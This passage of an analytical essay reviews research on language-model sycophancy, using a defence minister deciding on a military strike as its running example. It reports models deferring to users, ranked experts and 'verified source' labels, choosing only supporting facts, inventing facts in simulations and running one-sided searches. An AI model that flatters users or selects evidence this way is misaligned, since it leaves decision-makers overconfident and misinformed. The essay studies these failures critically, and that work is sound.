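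The researchers next tried to remove the bias. They compared a reward model's internal activity on answers that agreed and disagreed with the user, and deleted the direction in which it differed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, this reduced how often one reward model accepted wrong answers from users from 50.0% to 36.2%. But when the reward model was wrong and the user was right, the rate at which it accepted the user's answer also fell, from 82.6% to 37.2%. Across all five reward models and four tests, acceptance of correct suggestions fell in 18 of the 20 comparisons.

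In the MMLU case, the change prevents about 14 errors for every 100 questions where the user contradicts a correct answer, and causes about 45 for every 100 where the user corrects a wrong one. It therefore reduces total errors only if the first situation is more than three times as common as the second. That might be true of students guessing at exam answers, but it is much less likely with a minister who has read the intelligence.

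The method failed because these reward models represent agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong in much the same way. It worked well on a simpler bias against correct answers that open by admitting uncertainty. That bias lowered the reward models' accuracy by about 23 points on average, and deleting the direction for hedging almost eliminated the penalty. So developers may find it easier to get a memo that admits doubt than one that disagrees with the minister for the right reasons. Fein and colleagues did not train chatbots with the altered reward models, so nobody knows how much of the damage would carry over to a finished chatbot.

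Ignoring a user's opinion makes a model less sycophantic but also discards the information that opinion carries. In the earlier example, a model that disregarded the minister would stay at 40%, although the minister's inside knowledge justified 50%. That is much closer than the sycophantic 75%, but the model would still miss whatever the secret briefings revealed. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found the same trade-off when they switched off weights to reduce sycophancy, because those weights also helped models accept corrections from experts.

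The trade-off is worse when the model can't tell good suggestions from bad ones. In most of the model families that Seo and colleagues tested, larger models were better at resisting wrong opinions and also accepted correct ones more readily, presumably because they knew more of the answers. A user's liking for a text is weak evidence of its quality, so *From Constitutions to Control* could penalise deference to that opinion with little downside. Decisions about war are close to the worst case, because the leader's view may contain a lot of information the model cannot check.

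### Turning assertions into questions

Users can reduce sycophancy without retraining the model by changing what they type. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. The topics were hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They turned each question into ten assertions that either made or denied the same claim. They phrased these as bare statements, beliefs or convictions, and attributed the beliefs and convictions to either "I" or "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 prompts ten times, and two AI graders scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

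The researchers found that answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and answers to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the assertions, bare statements drew the least sycophancy and statements of conviction drew the most. Assertions phrased with "I believe" drew more than those phrased with "the user believes".

The researchers then tested remedies on the assertions. Their estimates imply that telling the model to respond "without being sycophantic" cut the odds of an answer scoring above any given level of sycophancy by a factor of about 1.9. The estimated factor was about 2.6 when the model restated the assertion as a question before answering, and about 5.4 when a separate model did the restating and passed on only the question. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction.

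The two-model version probably works best because the answering model never sees the user's opinion. Losing that information caused trouble for the reward models, but here a user such as a minister can make up for the loss by supplying the facts behind the opinion. Users can't do this if training has made the model ignore what they tell it.

These were single exchanges with artificial prompts, and most answers were only slightly sycophantic to begin with (the median score was 1). Dubois and colleagues also didn't check whether restating the questions made the answers more accurate.

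### The minister's request in three versions

Suppose the minister writes, "I'm convinced we should strike the depot this month. They won't retaliate." *Ask Don't Tell* predicts the most sycophancy here, because the message states a first-person conviction and asks no question. Adding "What do you think?" might not help much, because the opinions in Seo and colleagues' study swayed the models even though each came with a similar question. The most damaging wording used "we", as people drafting ministry papers routinely do: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this wording cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%.

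The minister could instead write, "Give me the strongest arguments for striking the depot this month." Dubois and colleagues didn't test requests like this one, but a model would probably respond with a one-sided memo. Even a perfectly candid model would do so, because that is what the minister asked for. The grading rules in *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, don't penalize a model merely for producing the copy that the user asked for, but they do penalize an answer that opens by leaving the reader with the user's favoured conclusion and mentions an important limitation only later. A memo that leaves retaliation to a short paragraph near the end would probably break that rule. Even a model with an excellent sycophancy score can't stop the minister from presenting the arguments to cabinet as an assessment, which is the worst outcome.

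A neutral version would be, "What is likely to happen if we strike the depot this month, and what is likely to happen if we wait?" The evidence suggests that a truly neutral question will produce little sycophancy. "Is there any good reason to wait?" is not neutral, because it reveals that the minister wants to strike. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found that leading questions were common when people asked chatbots about medical treatments, and that many of these questions suggested an inappropriate treatment. A chatbot that stores a profile of the minister may also be able to infer the minister's preferred answer before anyone asks.

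The neutral question still lacks the minister's inside knowledge, so the minister can add the relevant facts and their sources. If a secret briefing reports that half the neighbour's missile crews are on leave, the minister should tell the model about the report without saying what it seems to prove.

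## Whether models agree more with experts and people of high status

An experienced general's opinion of an attack plan is better evidence than a student's, so a model should agree with generals somewhat more. It is hard to work out how much more agreement their experience justifies.

### How much a general's opinion should count

Suppose a model has read the available facts and gives an attack plan a 40% chance of success. A general then writes, "It will work." The right response depends on how well this general tells good plans from bad ones. Commanders are often optimistic about their own plans, so suppose the general says this about 80% of the plans that later succeed and 50% of those that later fail.

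Of every 100 plans like this one, 40 would succeed, and the general would endorse 32 of them. The other 60 would fail, and the general would endorse 30 of those. That makes 62 endorsed plans, of which 32 succeed, or about 52%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(success, given the endorsement) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.52

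The rise from 40% to 52% is justified deference. If the model tells the general 80%, the other 28 points are sycophancy.

The formula depends on how selective the general is, not on rank. A general who endorses 60% of the plans that succeed and only 10% of those that fail would justify an estimate of 80%. One who endorses 95% of the successes and 90% of the failures should move the model to only about 41%, so confidence from a leader who favors most plans is weak evidence. The general's opinion also adds little if it rests on intelligence reports that the model has already read, because giving it more weight would count the same reports twice.

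A model rarely has this much detail about anyone's record. Researchers who test models on ordinary questions don't have it either, so they have to separate deference from sycophancy indirectly.

### Separating deference from sycophancy in experiments

One method compares the weight a model gives the user's opinion with the weight it gives the same opinion from somebody else. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for probabilities on uncertain questions, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. It asked each question without an opinion, then with a prediction from a stranger identified only by a common first name, and then with the same prediction from the user. Because a shift toward the stranger's prediction could be a reasonable response to a second opinion, *BASIL* counted only the further shift toward the user's prediction as sycophancy.

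All six models in the main comparison shifted further in response to the user's opinion than to the stranger's. From a starting probability of 50%, the average extra shift would move Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to about 76%, but GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 only to about 52%. GPT-4o mini's shift for the stranger was already equivalent to a move from 50% to 58%. Without the stranger for comparison, its whole shift for the user would have looked like sycophancy, when most of it was a response to being given any opinion.

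The comparison works less well for a general. A general's opinion deserves more weight than that of a stranger with a common first name, so some of the extra shift would be justified.

Atwell and colleagues also compared each answer with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates. The user's opinion usually made the error larger when a model was already overreacting to the evidence and, by luck, smaller when it was underreacting. A general who consults a model that underreacts to evidence could therefore get a better forecast because the model is sycophantic, which makes sycophancy hard to detect from accuracy alone.

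Another method is to measure how sure a model is before anyone disagrees with it. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models exam questions in medicine, economics and business, repeating each question 50 or 100 times, and treated a model as certain if it always gave the same answer. They then offered a new, wrong answer and asked the model to choose between that and its original one. In economics, the models switched 10.1% of the time on average when they were certain and 37.6% when they were not. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7% and 77%. In medical diagnosis, the averages were closer, at 29.0% and 39.6%.

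Guo and colleagues call switching answers under certainty "pure sycophancy" and argue that studies that ignore uncertainty overestimate it. But their measure of certainty only measures consistency. A model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, and switching is then not obviously a mistake. The figure for uncertain models is probably more relevant to questions about war, because few models could be certain whether a neighbour will retaliate. Models would then switch more often, and it would be harder to say how much of that switching was wrong.

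### Studies in which claimed expertise barely mattered

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven small models of similar size agreed more with users who claimed expertise. The user always backed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice exam question, and the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. Some users said they were beginners and others said they were advanced, for example a professor of computer science, but this changed each model's rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points. Beginners and professors also produced largely overlapping patterns of activity inside the models, which suggests that the models hardly distinguished between them.

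Seo and colleagues found much the same in the 14 models they tested. The models' accuracy varied by no more than two percentage points depending on whether users called themselves experts in the subject, experts in something else or non-experts. Users' power over the model also made little difference, as saying "I will be evaluating your response" had nearly the same effect as saying "I always trust AI expertise."

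How sure the user sounded and who else held the opinion did matter. "I am not very sure" was the least persuasive wording. Attributing a wrong opinion to an unnamed expert in the field cut average accuracy by 16 points, more than any other wording except "we think", which ministry papers often use.

The same experiment offers some evidence on whether models become more careful when a lot depends on the answer. Seo and colleagues told the models in some prompts that the response would be used for a very important project, and in others that the user was just curious. Accuracy differed by at most four points. This result gives no sign that high stakes make models much more independent, although mentioning an important project in a prompt is very different from asking about a decision to go to war.

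These results mostly support premise 2, which requires only that models agree too much with experts, even if no more than with other users. In both studies, self-described experts received about as much excess agreement as anyone else.

### Studies in which rank mattered a great deal

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) found that rank had a large effect on three small models. They gave the models questions from medical licensing exams, each followed by a hint in favour of a wrong answer. The hint came from a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The first-year student's hint had almost no effect. The same hint from the physician cut accuracy from roughly 60% to 34% for Gemma 2 9B, 29% for Qwen3 8B and 15% for Llama 3.1 8B.

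Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. In one example, Gemma correctly reasoned that a diabetic patient who had stopped taking insulin would have low bicarbonate in the urine, but then chose the physician's answer, which listed it as high.

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) had already reported a similar effect of rank in 11 models, using four ranks each for medicine, law and mathematics. The effect was clearest in a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on a medical exam, where a wrong hint lowered accuracy by 1.9 points when it came from a first-year student and by 35.6 when it came from a physician. The physician's wrong hint also made the model more confident. But a correct hint from the physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points, so a model that ignored rank would also have lost a lot of help.

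Results for some of the other models were less consistent. Qwen 2.5 14B did better at algebra after wrong hints from every rank, perhaps because it scored only 29.5% without hints, but the gain shrank as the rank rose. The two studies also share two researchers and a hint format, so their findings are not fully independent.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, used a different design and larger models. They asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that a group of friends, experts or other AI models had all given the same answer. When nine experts were unanimously wrong, the models followed them on 36.5% of reading questions, 39.0% of reasoning questions and 63.9% of moral questions. The corresponding figures for nine other AI models were 16.0%, 15.5% and 38.7%, and those for friends were similar.

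In a second experiment, one human disagreed with one AI model. The models being tested seldom changed their original answer. When they did, they moved toward the human 81% to 95% of the time if the human was an expert, but usually toward the AI model if the human was a friend.

### Why the studies disagree

The results line up with whose opinion the model saw.

| Study | Whose opinion | Questions | Effect of expertise or rank |
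|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The user's | Academic exams | At most 4.4 points |
| Seo and colleagues | The user's | Trivia and science | At most 2 points |
| Joswin and colleagues | A third party's | Medical exams | Almost none for a student, a collapse for a physician |
| Mammen and colleagues | A third party's | Medicine, law, algebra | Generally grows with rank |
| Bajaj and Tiganj | A third party's | Reading, reasoning, morality | Experts beat friends by 20 points or more |

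Differences between models can't explain the pattern, because Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both kinds of experiment. It gave nearly the same weight to a self-described professor as to a beginner, yet its accuracy fell by about three-quarters when it was given a physician's hint. Guo and colleagues found a related effect within a single study, where models generally gave way more often to "the attending physician" or "a panel of senior economists" than to a user who wrote "I believe". The paper describes this as deference to the user's expertise, but the experts in those prompts were third parties.

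Models don't favour third parties in general. In *BASIL*, they moved further for the user than for the stranger, and Wang and colleagues found more agreement with "I believe" than with "They believe". The evidence fits an ordering in which models give the least weight to a stranger, somewhat more to the user and the most to a reported expert. The models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, ranked strangers, users and professors in the same order. It is less clear why models discount a user's own credentials, since they can verify neither a user's claim to be an expert nor a user's report of what a physician thinks.

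There is only poor evidence that models respond to institutional titles, such as "board-certified physician", and not to descriptions of skill, such as "expert in this area". The professor's title had almost no effect in the study by Wang and colleagues, and the experts in Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts were very persuasive without titles.

Another explanation from Seo and colleagues is that earlier studies often included disputable questions, such as who is the father of physics, whereas each of their own questions had one verifiable answer. This can't be the main reason either, since medical exam questions also have settled answers and rank mattered a great deal there. But how disputable a question is may affect how much models defer overall. The nine experts were most persuasive on moral questions, where the models' unaided answers were also least reliable, and the decision whether to attack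 a missile depot is at least as open to dispute as those questions.

Where the opinion appears in the prompt could explain some of the difference. Joswin and colleagues point out that they placed the hint after the question, while Wang and colleagues placed the user's opinion before it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it increased deference in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. However, Seo and colleagues also put the opinion after the question and still found that the user's expertise barely mattered.

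The best explanation therefore remains whether the opinion is the user's own or someone else's. If that is right, the title would make a model only slightly more likely to agree with a minister who writes "As defence minister, I think the strike will work", but could make it much more likely to agree when an aide writes "The defence minister thinks the strike will work".

### What models infer from a user's identity

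A model can also adjust its answers to users who haven't stated an opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to comment on short invented news items that contained evidence for both the left and the right. Some prompts described the American political group the user belonged to, some gave the user's opinion, and some did both. AI judges scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

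All 13 models leaned toward the politics they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no view. The models that did this most were often the least moved by stated opinions. Kimi K2.5's answers to right-leaning and left-leaning groups differed by as much as 15.8 points, but when users stated an opinion without mentioning a group, its answers moved slightly away from that opinion. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of only 4.6 points between groups but 10.3 between opposite opinions. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed most of the effect in Kimi K2.5.

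Information about the user's identity also produced a less visible bias. The judges found that answers left out one side's facts 9% of the time when the models were given no information about the user, 20% when they were given only the user's group and 28% when they were given only the user's opinion. This weakens the advice to ask neutral questions. If a ministry's software tells the model who is asking, even a neutral question could get an answer that suits the views of an official known to be hawkish.

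In some cases, models followed the stereotype of the user's group over the user's stated opinion. When a user from a strongly conservative group argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B both moved almost seven points to the right. By analogy, if a minister from a hawkish party privately doubted a military strike, a model might still repeat the party's view.

The exact scores need some caution, because the judges' ratings correlated only moderately with people's ratings in a check of 100 answers. The groups also differed in political type, not in rank. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine leading models personal information about users. This made the models more emotionally accommodating, but its effect on their independence of judgment depended on the role, which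 is another reason not to generalise.

### Deference to a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared the effect of a user who claims expertise with that of an impersonal source. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a wrong answer, introduced by either "According to the verified source, the answer is" or "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is". When the wrong answer was attributed to the source, seven models changed between 45% and 88% of the answers they had got right on their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 0.6%.

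The table shows how much each version raised the share of wrong answers, in percentage points, for five of the models.

| Model | Verified source | User claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |

The gap was smaller in other models. The user's claim had 85% of the source's effect in Qwen3.5 and 75% in OLMo 3.1, while OLMo 2 responded about equally to both.

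The right-hand column is the best evidence against premise 2. A user who claimed expertise hardly changed the answers of any of the three commercial models at the top of the table, so on trivia they showed almost none of the excess agreement that the premise describes. Two of them still gave up many correct answers when the same claim appeared to come from a source.

In all five open models, a note worded as a hedged suggestion overturned the fewest answers, and one that used the word "verified" overturned the most. A plain factual note of the same length, with no appeal to authority, overturned at most 2.9%.

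Deferring to a source is sometimes right. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one answer and gives 5% to another, and a source that is right 95% of the time supports the second. By Bayes' rule, the second answer is now slightly more likely than the first (0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, against 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045), even if the source gives that same answer every time it is wrong. A model that trusts the label "verified" should therefore change its answer quite often. Its mistake is to trust the label, since anyone who can add text to the prompt can write it.

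Training a model to resist its users may not make it resist other sources. Kumar and Chopra identified the internal activity that accompanied claims from users and claims attributed to other sources, then removed each pattern separately. In three open models, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user pattern cut it by 11 at most. The two patterns overlap heavily, which would make sense if sycophancy is partly a tendency to update too much on any claim in the prompt, but they differ enough to need separate treatment.

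In *BASIL*, Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to give probabilities consistent with its own earlier estimates. After training, the model gave the user much less extra weight over the stranger, but mainly because it had begun to follow the stranger too.

It wouldn't make sense to train models to ignore sources, because a ministry wants its model to rely on a good intelligence report. Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the models still benefited from correct sources once the source pattern was gone.

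### When staff write the leader's belief down

These findings suggest that a leader's belief may influence a model most after someone has written it into a document. This is an inference, since none of these experiments followed an opinion from a meeting into a document and then into a prompt.

Suppose a defence minister remarks in a meeting that a neighbouring country won't retaliate. An aide drafting the planning paper writes, "Retaliation is assessed as unlikely." Someone later uploads the paper and asks a model, in neutral terms, what would happen after a strike. The minister's opinion now appears in the prompt as an official finding, and a model that would have questioned the remark may build on it instead.

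Copying makes this worse. If three departments repeat the aide's sentence in their own papers, the model receives three sources that agree, although all of them go back to one remark by the minister. *Token-Level Diagnosis* found that all five models deferred much more to several authorities who agreed than to a single one, and Bajaj and Tiganj found that experts became more persuasive as their number grew. That extra weight would be justified if the departments had made independent assessments, but here the three papers together should count no more than the minister's remark alone.

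Officials would also find this harder to notice than ordinary sycophancy, because comparing memos might not expose it. If the minister and a colleague who opposes the strike each upload the same planning paper, the model may give both of them the minister's view and cite the paper for it. Strictly speaking, the model is not being sycophantic toward the minister, because it would give anyone the same answer, but the minister's view is still confirmed.

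The effect may be weaker here than in the trivia experiments. Ministries seldom label their papers as verified sources, and "assessed as unlikely" is closer to the hedged wording that persuaded models least. An official might also ask the model to criticise the paper's assumptions, which none of the trivia prompts did. Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a model can keep to correct answers it has learned, although no model can have learned in advance what a neighbouring government will do.

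Labelling the sentence as the minister's personal view might not help much, since that makes the minister a high-ranking third party, like the physician in the medical hints. It would probably be safer for the aide to record what the minister's view is based on, so that the model and everyone else can judge the evidence.

### No test of generals, ministers or chief executives

No published experiment appears to vary military rank, public office or corporate seniority, with either real or invented leaders. The closest evidence comes from experiments that vary medical rank, and it may be a poor guide. A physician outranks a student and also knows more medicine, so these results can't separate respect for knowledge from respect for status. People in political office often have high status without matching expertise. A defence minister may never have served in the armed forces, and a model that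 responds only to expertise would have little reason to defer to the minister's military judgment.

A model's training data probably contains a lot about a sitting president, including past forecasts that went wrong, so the model could give the president's opinion more or less weight than an unnamed head of state's.

A useful experiment would give a model the same plan and facts each time, but attribute the same opinion of the plan to a lieutenant, a general or a minister with no military background. The leader would speak directly in half the prompts, and a staff paper would report the leader's view in the other half. Each prompt would also state how often the person had endorsed plans that succeeded and plans that failed, so that researchers could calculate how far the opinion should shift the model's estimate. With the record in the earlier example, the estimate should rise from 40% to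 52% whoever holds the opinion. If it rose to 52% for the lieutenant and 65% for the minister, the extra 13 points would be due to the minister's office alone.

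## How selected evidence can make a rational person overconfident

A model's agreement does no harm if the leader sees through it, but Premise 3 is that leaders often won't. Even leaders who aren't vain can be misled. Two papers from February 2026 show that a person who weighs every piece of evidence by the rules of probability can still become far too confident if someone else has chosen the evidence to fit what that person already thinks.

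### Three points in favour of the strike

Suppose the defence minister is 70% sure that a strike on the missile depot would go unanswered, and tells the model so. The model replies with three supporting points. The neighbour's army is short of ammunition, its president faces an election, and it let a similar strike pass six years ago. All three are true, and the minister judges each to be twice as likely if the belief is right as if it is wrong. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds:

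new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The minister starts out 70% confident, which is odds of 7 to 3. Each point doubles the odds, so the minister's confidence rises to 82%, then 90%, then 95%.

The minister's arithmetic is correct, but it uses the wrong probabilities. The evidence is that the model presented three such points, and it might have found three equally good ones if the belief were false. If it would have done so either way, the evidence is equally likely whether the belief is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the minister should still be 70% sure.

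How close real advice comes to this depends on how much material the model can choose from. Suppose each relevant fact supports the belief with a probability of two-thirds if the belief is true and one-third if it is false, and the model reports three supporting facts whenever it can find them. If only four relevant facts exist, a report of three supporting ones should raise the minister's confidence from 70% to about 93%. With ten facts, their confidence should rise to only 77%, and with 20 it should barely rise above 70%. A model trained on a large part of the written history of war will usually have many facts to choose from.

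True statements can mislead the minister, who reads three reasons for calm and none for alarm and concludes that there is little to be alarmed about. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, discusses a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but can leave some out. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky adds that the listener's confidence should drop when the arguer stops talking, because no more points are coming. By the same logic, if a model known to favour its user's plan can find only one weak argument for it, that is evidence against the plan.

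The excess confidence matters most when contrary evidence arrives. Suppose an intelligence analyst, working independently, brings a report that is half as likely if the minister is right as if the minister is wrong. The report should lower the minister's confidence from 70% to 54%, which might be enough to postpone the strike, but a minister who is already 95% sure would drop only to 90%. It would take three such reports to bring that minister back to 70%, the level of confidence before consulting the model.

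### When the user's own guess selects the data

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths generalize this. A person sees data consistent with several hypotheses, guesses one, and tells a chatbot. An impartial chatbot ignores the guess and supplies examples of how the world really works. As these accumulate, a Bayesian's beliefs converge on the hypothesis that fits the world best. A sycophantic chatbot instead supplies examples of what the world would look like if the guess were right, and the person treats them as ordinary evidence.

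Call the first data d₀, the guess h\*, and the chatbot's example d₁. The impartial chatbot draws d₁ from the true process, and the sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h\*). Either way, the person updates the probability of each hypothesis h in the usual manner:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Batista and Griffiths average this over every guess the person might make and every example the sycophantic chatbot might then give. The result is exactly p(h | d₀), the belief the person started with.

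In the model, people voice each hypothesis with a probability equal to their confidence in it. If 100 officials are each 70% sure that the neighbour won't retaliate against the strike, about 70 will tell the chatbot that it won't and about 30 that it will. After long conversations, each official is almost certain of the hypothesis they voiced. Their average belief that the neighbour won't retaliate is still 70%, whatever it would really do, so the group has learned nothing even though each official now feels sure.

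The average stays the same only because some officials voice the view they find less likely. If all 100 state the view they lean toward, all 100 end up almost certain that the neighbour won't retaliate. Ministers who write to an AI about a plan they favour probably behave more like this, so the theoretical model may be too optimistic about them.

To test the prediction on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted an experiment that the psychologist Wason published in 1960. Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule, and let them propose other triples to work it out. Many guessed something like "even numbers rising by two", tried 8-10-12, were told that it fitted, and grew more confident. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so only a triple that didn't fit their guess could have shown them they were wrong.

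In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers were even, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the triples. In each of three rounds, 557 participants recruited online saw a triple, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The table shows the results for four versions of the chatbot.

| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
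|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The standard chatbot, in the bottom row, had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm participants' guesses, and the differences between those two rows are small enough to be chance. A fifth version was told to praise participants' thinking but not which triples to show, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. That is no worse than the standard chatbot's result, which suggests that the harm came from the choice of examples and not from the praise. Removing compliments from a ministry's software would therefore not solve the problem.

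Most people who saw random triples also failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell by an average of 57 points, so they had reason to keep looking.

The evidence on discovery is weaker than the evidence on confidence. The difference between the confirming and contradicting chatbots (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant, so the evidence comes mainly from the group shown random triples. More people also dropped out of that group (about 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group), though probably too few to explain a fivefold difference in discovery. The typical participant spent about five minutes on a number puzzle with nothing at stake and couldn't propose their own triples. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show that people would have done better alone.

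### A simulated conversation that runs away

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The simulated user starts by giving each answer a 50% probability. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, the chatbot privately looks up two facts and reports one, and the user updates by Bayes' rule. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth.

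The chatbot is sycophantic in a fixed share of rounds, π. In those rounds it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, true or invented. In the other rounds it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully. A "delusional spiral" is a conversation in which the user's confidence in the false answer rises over time. Chandra and colleagues call the spiral catastrophic if that confidence ever passes 99%, whether or not any harm follows. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π.

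Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic in one round out of ten, and happened in half of all conversations when it was sycophantic in every round. The replies of a chatbot that is always sycophantic contain no information about the world, so the user's first opinion, which is effectively random, determines what they end up believing. A comparison chatbot that invented facts just as often, but at random, misled fewer users, so agreeing with the user adds to the harm of fabrication.

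Chandra and colleagues next limited the chatbot to true statements. Catastrophic spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common at higher values of π, and the increase was significant even when π was one round in ten.

In the simulation, only 40% of facts point toward the false answer, but a chatbot with two facts to choose from has at least one that does in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²). A user who keeps stating the false belief to a chatbot that is always sycophantic will therefore see mostly facts that support it. With ten facts to choose from, the chatbot could find a supporting fact in 99% of rounds.

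The other remedy was to warn the user. The informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how often, and so has to learn about the chatbot and the world at the same time. Suppose the minister thinks the model is equally likely to report facts at random or to select supporting ones, of which it has plenty. The three supporting points should then raise the minister's confidence from 70% to only 74%. They should also raise, from 50% to 82%, the minister's suspicion that the model is selecting its facts.

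Warnings helped a great deal. The chart of catastrophic spirals goes up to 60% for users who suspect nothing but only 1.5% for informed users, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The rate for informed users was still significantly above the impartial baseline when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds. It declined when the chatbot was sycophantic in 60% or more of rounds, because constant flattery is easy to detect. Users who decide that the chatbot is unreliable stay near 50% confidence, so they avoid false confidence but also stop learning from the chatbot.

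Surprisingly, combining the two remedies worked less well than informing users alone. The truthful chatbot caused more catastrophic spirals among informed users than the one that made things up, probably because selecting facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing them. This matters for a ministry that relies on citations to check its software, because a citation lets the reader verify a fact but doesn't show whether the model left out others.

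The "ideal Bayesian" user who suspects nothing calculates perfectly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot reports facts at random. When a Bayesian's assumptions about a source are correct, someone who starts at 50% has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer. The large effects in both papers therefore come from people not knowing that someone has selected the evidence.

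Chandra and colleagues respond that small rates still matter, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. This argument works well for the public but less well for heads of government, because there are only about 200 of them. However, a mistaken head of government can do far more harm than a mistaken ordinary user.

### Which assumptions hold for a leader with a staff

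In these models, users fare worst when they don't know how the chatbot chose the evidence, have no other source and never ask for the other side. A minister's position is better in some ways and worse in others.

Ordinary users know what they typed, but a minister often gets the model's answer from an aide without the prompt, and so can't tell whether the aide asked a neutral question or only for arguments in favour. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that many people discount an agreeable chatbot's advice, but a minister who hasn't seen the prompt can't adjust for it. Aides could easily fix this by attaching the prompt to the memo.

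If the model also did the research, even the aide may not know what it left out. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models a search tool and small collections of invented documents, some of which supported a wrong answer. In one condition, the user suggested the wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. The suggestion cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 percentage points, and its searches returned documents that contradicted the user 41 points less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect.

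Some of the drop may be mechanical, because a search that includes the suggested name will tend to return documents that mention it. A minister could still be misled. The model's report could accurately summarize everything it found, and neither the minister nor the aide would see that the search was one-sided.

A leader's biggest advantage over the simulated user is having other sources. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, while a minister also has diplomats, an intelligence service and colleagues who oppose the strike. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) extends the simulation with equations from physics. In its model, the user's scepticism pulls the belief back from the extremes while the chatbot's agreement pushes it toward them. If the agreement is stronger than a critical level, the belief settles at one extreme or the other, and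 a slight initial leaning can decide which. Strong and genuine outside evidence can still reverse the belief, although this is harder when the chatbot keeps answering with selected facts. These results come from the equations alone, with no data from real users.

Outside evidence helps less if the leader then asks the model about it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations of this kind and found that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. A minister who shows the model the analyst's report could be given reasons to dismiss it.

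Staff may also all use the same model. If three aides each ask it to support the minister's view and each brings back three different points, a minister who treats all nine as independent evidence will go from 70% confidence to 99.9%, when the right level may still be about 70%.

Staff also have reasons to agree with their superiors. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* cites a 1993 paper by the economist Prendergast, which showed that subordinates tend to conform when they are evaluated by their superior's opinion. The sycophancy paper also explains why officials might check the wrong memos. If they are blamed for an error only when it leads the ministry away from its existing position, they have good reason to check advice that contradicts that position and accept supporting advice unchecked. This filters the ministry's evidence even if its software is not sycophantic.

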